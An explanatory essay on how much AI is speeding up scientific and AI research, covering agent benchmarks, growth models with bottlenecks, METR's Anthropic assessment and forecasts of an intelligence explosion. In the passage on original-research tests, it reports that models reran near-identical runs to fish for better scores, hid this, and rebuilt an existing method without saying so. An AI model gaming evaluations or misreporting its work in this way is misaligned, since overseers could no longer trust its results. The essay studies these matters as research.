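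None of these choices was a mistake, so the participants did not miss any errors. But the result weakens a safeguard that science relies on. If ten teams analyse the same question separately and reach the same answer, readers usually treat that as strong support. If all ten used the same agent and accepted its preferences, they may have agreed because of those preferences, and their studies are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

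Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in the World Bank blog post *AI is writing more research code*, report that agents scored 77 to 81 percent on the test they use to hire research assistants. However, the agents' code was hard to read because it was complex and the reasons for its analytical decisions were unclear. The post also cites a benchmark of econometric tasks in which agents got 79 percent of the results right without running their code, and 97 percent once they could run and correct it.

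AI can take over some of the checking. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how many errors language models find in policy studies. The first models trained to reason step by step found about 30 percent. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, the best model found 99 percent on test cases with a single error. The price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. But a model that finds every error can still raise many false alarms, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured false alarms on an older model than the one that reached 99 percent.

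False alarms matter because a person has to look into each one. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 published economics articles, using the data and code posted with them. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them (78 percent), counting appendices. Many of these may be trivial, such as a rounding difference in a footnote, but a reader can't tell from the flag alone which ones point to a wrong conclusion. At half an hour per article, checking them would take one economist about 1,700 hours, most of a working year.

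## What the measurements imply for takeoff speed

Anthropic's trial found that coding agents helped social scientists start more projects, but it found no clear increase in the number of papers they finished within six months. Many people who expect a fast takeoff could accept that result and still expect AI to transform science soon, because they think advances in AI will speed up further AI progress.

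### The claims

In the 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that people use the tools from each stage of technology to build the next, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade of this century ran at the rate reached by its end, the century would bring 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460, years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, close to Kurzweil's own figure of about 20,000.

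The main evidence was that computation got cheaper for a century, through relays, vacuum tubes and integrated circuits. But companies kept chips improving steadily only by employing ever more researchers. That looks more like progress that needs constant outside help than progress that speeds itself up.

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives, meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel prize winners in most fields. Amodei argues that most progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, and that a large supply of brilliant researchers could make them ten times as often. He expects slow experiments, missing data and regulation to keep the speedup to a factor of ten rather than a thousand.

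Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought make a narrower claim about AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do the work of expert AI researchers add to the research workforce, which builds better AI, which enlarges the workforce again. The loop needs only better software, so it could run on the chips that companies already own. In 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden guessed that such a loop had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten.

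### When growth speeds itself up

Economists often write the growth of knowledge as

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E^m.

The growth rate of knowledge is A^(−b) × E^m, where A is the stock of knowledge and E is research effort. The exponent m measures how much discovery speeds up with more effort. If m is 1, doubling effort doubles the rate of discovery, but m is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder discoveries become as knowledge grows. If b is above zero and effort stays fixed, growth slows.

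If effort grows in proportion to knowledge, so that E = cA where c is constant, the growth rate becomes c^m × A^(m−b). This rate rises with A only if m is greater than b. The table assumes that b is 1 and that the first doubling of A takes a year.

| m | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

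In the bottom row, all the later doublings, however many there are, finish within 41 months of the start. No real quantity grows without limit, so m or b would have to change before then, but a lot of growth could happen first. The ratio m/b equals r, the returns to research effort.

For the United States economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimated that b is about three times m, far from the threshold. In most fields, research effort also doesn't automatically grow in step with knowledge, since a better theory of protein folding doesn't produce more biologists. In AI research it can, because doubling A, the efficiency of AI algorithms, lets a company run twice as many copies of its AI researchers on the same chips.

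In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how close AI research is to the threshold at which AI progress would sustain its own acceleration. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. They calculate that AI would reach the threshold if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9 percent gain per point would multiply productivity by 2.4, and a 15 percent gain would multiply it by 4. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and that the 9 percent figure has been rising.

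### Bottlenecks in the model

The growth equation treats research effort as one quantity, although research consists of many tasks. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that when AI automates only some tasks in an economy that needs all of them, the tasks that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending and determine how fast the economy grows. Benjamin Jones later applied the idea to research budgets.

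In Jones's model, the speedup from AI depends on how the results of different tasks combine. Suppose a laboratory spends equally on all its tasks, and AI then does half of them instantly and for free. If every project needs the tasks in fixed proportions, the laboratory can move the freed half of its budget to the remaining tasks and complete at most twice as many projects. If doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another, the gain is larger.

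| How the tasks combine | Gain from unlimited speed on half of them |
|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 2 times |
| Harmonic mean | 4 times |
| Halfway between harmonic and geometric mean | 8 times |
| Geometric mean | no limit |

The last row shows how much depends on this assumption. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, used code output as evidence of which row applies. If half of a researcher's time went to work other than coding, and that work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double the output of useful code. Anthropic reported that its code output had risen eightfold. Either the bottleneck is not that strict, or Anthropic's staff now write a lot of code of little value. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling.

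Bottlenecks also change the condition for accelerating growth. In Jones's model, a 1 percent improvement in AI raises research output by s percent, where s is AI's share of the research budget. Growth accelerates only if m × s is greater than b. With m at 1.5 and b at 1, as in the bottom row of the growth table, AI's share must exceed two thirds.

AI's share of spending also shrinks as AI becomes cheaper. Under the harmonic mean, if AI does 90 percent of the tasks, its share starts at 90 percent, so growth accelerates. Once AI is about 20 times as cost-effective as people at those tasks, its share has fallen to two thirds and the acceleration stops. Growth can accelerate again only if AI takes over some of the remaining 10 percent of tasks.

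*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways AI can improve. Efficiency is how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do. A model that counts only efficiency implies that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper rejects this as implausible. A company with a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher may therefore make little progress on tasks that need a good one.

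### The case for a slow takeoff

The measurements from other sciences fit the bottleneck model well. AlphaFold 2 made predicting a protein's structure almost free, yet laboratories deposited about as many experimental structures as before. Insilico halved the time needed for early work on rentosertib, which will shorten the drug's whole development by about a sixth. Even in Anthropic's scenario where AI automates all non-physical work, laboratory fields produce only 3 to 4 times as much research, well short of the tenfold gain Amodei expects. If large task speed-ups keep producing only small gains in field and downstream output, the world will change over decades.

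People who expect a faster takeoff can reasonably argue that experience with AlphaFold 2 is a poor guide to what agents will do. AlphaFold 2 automated one step, while a general-purpose agent can search the literature, write the code, run the analysis and draft the paper, which speeds up a larger share of a project.

They can also argue that AI research resembles mathematics more than biology. An AI experiment is a program, so it needs no cells, furnaces or patients, and the result often arrives within hours. In mathematics, where almost all the work is thinking and checking, AI settled about a third of the most discussed open problems in six months.

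The comparison with mathematics is only partly right. Failed proofs cost OpenAI so little that its model was worth running even though it failed on nine problems out of ten. A failed training experiment can cost far more. Researchers also have no equivalent of Lean to check whether a new training method will still work at a hundred times the scale. And people can't speed up the supply of chips nearly as fast as software. OpenAI, for example, needed about two years to get from a finished chip design to volume production. AI companies have begun to publish data on how much these differences matter.

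### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how its research staff use coding agents. In mid-August the agents together put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Staff report that agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. OpenAI still expects overall progress to rise by less than these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and because experiments need computing power.

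In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that agents working without help completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varied a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75 percent of those that involved code for running finished models.

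A doubling in seven months is fast, but if a project consisted of ten such tasks, and each succeeded independently 46 percent of the time, an agent would finish the project unaided about once in 2,400 attempts. Someone would have to step in at roughly every second task. In the September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The 46 percent also depends on which tasks researchers hand over. They probably keep the ones they expect an agent to fail, which makes agents look more capable than they are. As agents improve, researchers hand over harder work, which hides some of the improvement.

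### Tests of original research

Epoch AI tested whether a model could come up with a new method, which OpenAI's researchers still do themselves (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train a language model after its main training. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had internet access or had seen the paper on that method.

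GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain by a generous count, but its method made training much slower. At similar running times, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs so that luck would improve their scores, and neither was open about it. Fable 5 described the reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would therefore have to check every result.

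Newer models still did not match the human method, even though they had probably learned about it in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the method without saying so. This suggests that agents struggle both to come up with research ideas and to carry them out.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from a test based on two unpublished conference papers. Agents received each paper's central question, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the agents' results in both cases.

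Epoch AI tested one method and the other study tested two papers, which is too few to estimate how often agents would succeed across AI research. Neither tested the way companies work, with people choosing the ideas and agents doing much of the rest.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer to that arrangement. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a task speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain over an earlier model on a single well-defined task, and the gain over working without AI would be larger.

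The best evidence for a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They tracked Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

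The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The index also consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, the kind agents do best.

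METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take the conclusion that matters most here on trust. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) METR took no payment from Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

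Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would mean for individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
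2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' contribution must rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more, perhaps 10 times.
4. Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close.

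The second step is the weakest. If researchers' work counted for 70 percent of the process instead of half, they would need to be only about 5 times as productive to triple the gain in algorithms. If it counted for 30 percent, they would need to be about 39 times as productive. The staff estimates don't settle which share is right, since people judge their own time savings badly.

If Cotra is right, researchers at Anthropic became about ten times as productive and the company's progress doubled. Other sciences show the same pattern of overall progress rising much less than researchers' productivity, although a doubling of a whole company's progress is much bigger than anything measured in structural biology or drug development. It is also hard to reconcile with Cunningham and colleagues' finding in September that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself, unless the loop has strengthened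 quickly. A doubling does not by itself show that the loop can now sustain itself, because Anthropic also keeps adding computing power.

### Forecasts in November 2026

METR's estimate changed several people's forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, the team reported that its timelines had hardly changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this point soonest, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think it is likely to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

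They take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of a 90 percent acceleration is 72 percent. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of this happening by November 2026. They then estimate the date in several ways.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that reach 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
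| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much each ECI point helps researchers | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many tasks AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that researchers report | mid-2028 |

The methods roughly agree, but most of them rely on data from one company, so they are much weaker evidence than five independent estimates would be. The forecast is also sensitive to METR's choices. With the figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same arithmetic would give a speed-up from AI of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, that is the top of the range that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, 1.15 to 1.3. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why their model had been wrong, which is a reason to treat the new dates as uncertain too.

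The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar change for a different reason. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. That inference holds only if AI research resembles mathematics, and the Epoch AI test gives some reason to doubt that it does, though the test used models that are now several months old.

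Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Someone who takes a 20 percent chance seriously would want to prepare for that earlier outcome too.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued in 2025 that AI could slow science, set out a fourth position with Rishi Bommasani on 10 November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think that people and organisations, which change slowly, will determine how fast its effects arrive. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. The experiments on original research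 so far support this last point.

### AI ability and the wider economy

Patel and Lifland's team mostly forecast what AI will be able to do, while Kapoor and colleagues mostly forecast its effects. Both forecasts could be right, since a company might have AI that outperforms every human expert while hospitals, factories and regulators work much as they do now.

Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their model by separating narrow abilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. A loop among the narrow abilities could accelerate for some time while the broad ones improved at the old pace. Epoch AI's tests on its own office work hint at such a gap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models do the organisation's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable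 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them led the ECI. All of these tasks are done on a computer, without a laboratory or patients.

The economy has bottlenecks too. If software made up 2 percent of what a country produces and AI made all of it free, output would rise by about 2 percent, by the same formula as for a laboratory. Growth would stay modest until AI could also do much of the work in construction, health care, farming and transport.

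The records from drugs, materials and chips are mainly evidence about this slower process. If AI surpassed every human expert in 2027 and designed an excellent drug at the start of 2028, patients would get it in the middle of 2039 at the usual pace of animal tests, trials and review. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients and a lot of time to see an effect. The best support for this is the first Covid-19 vaccine in the United States, which went from the virus's genetic sequence to emergency authorisation in 11 months. It worked very well, governments paid to run steps at the same time, and so many people were catching the virus that the trial produced a result quickly. A drug for a disease that worsens over years, such as the lung scarring that rentosertib treats, would have at most the first two of these advantages.

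Those records are much weaker evidence about how soon a company could build AI that surpasses its own researchers, because that work needs no patients and, at least until chips run short, no new factories. Better AI could also be dangerous without going through a clinical trial, since today's computers would be enough for it to find flaws in software or deceive people. A takeoff in AI abilities could therefore be well under way before it appeared in any count of drugs, materials or economic output.
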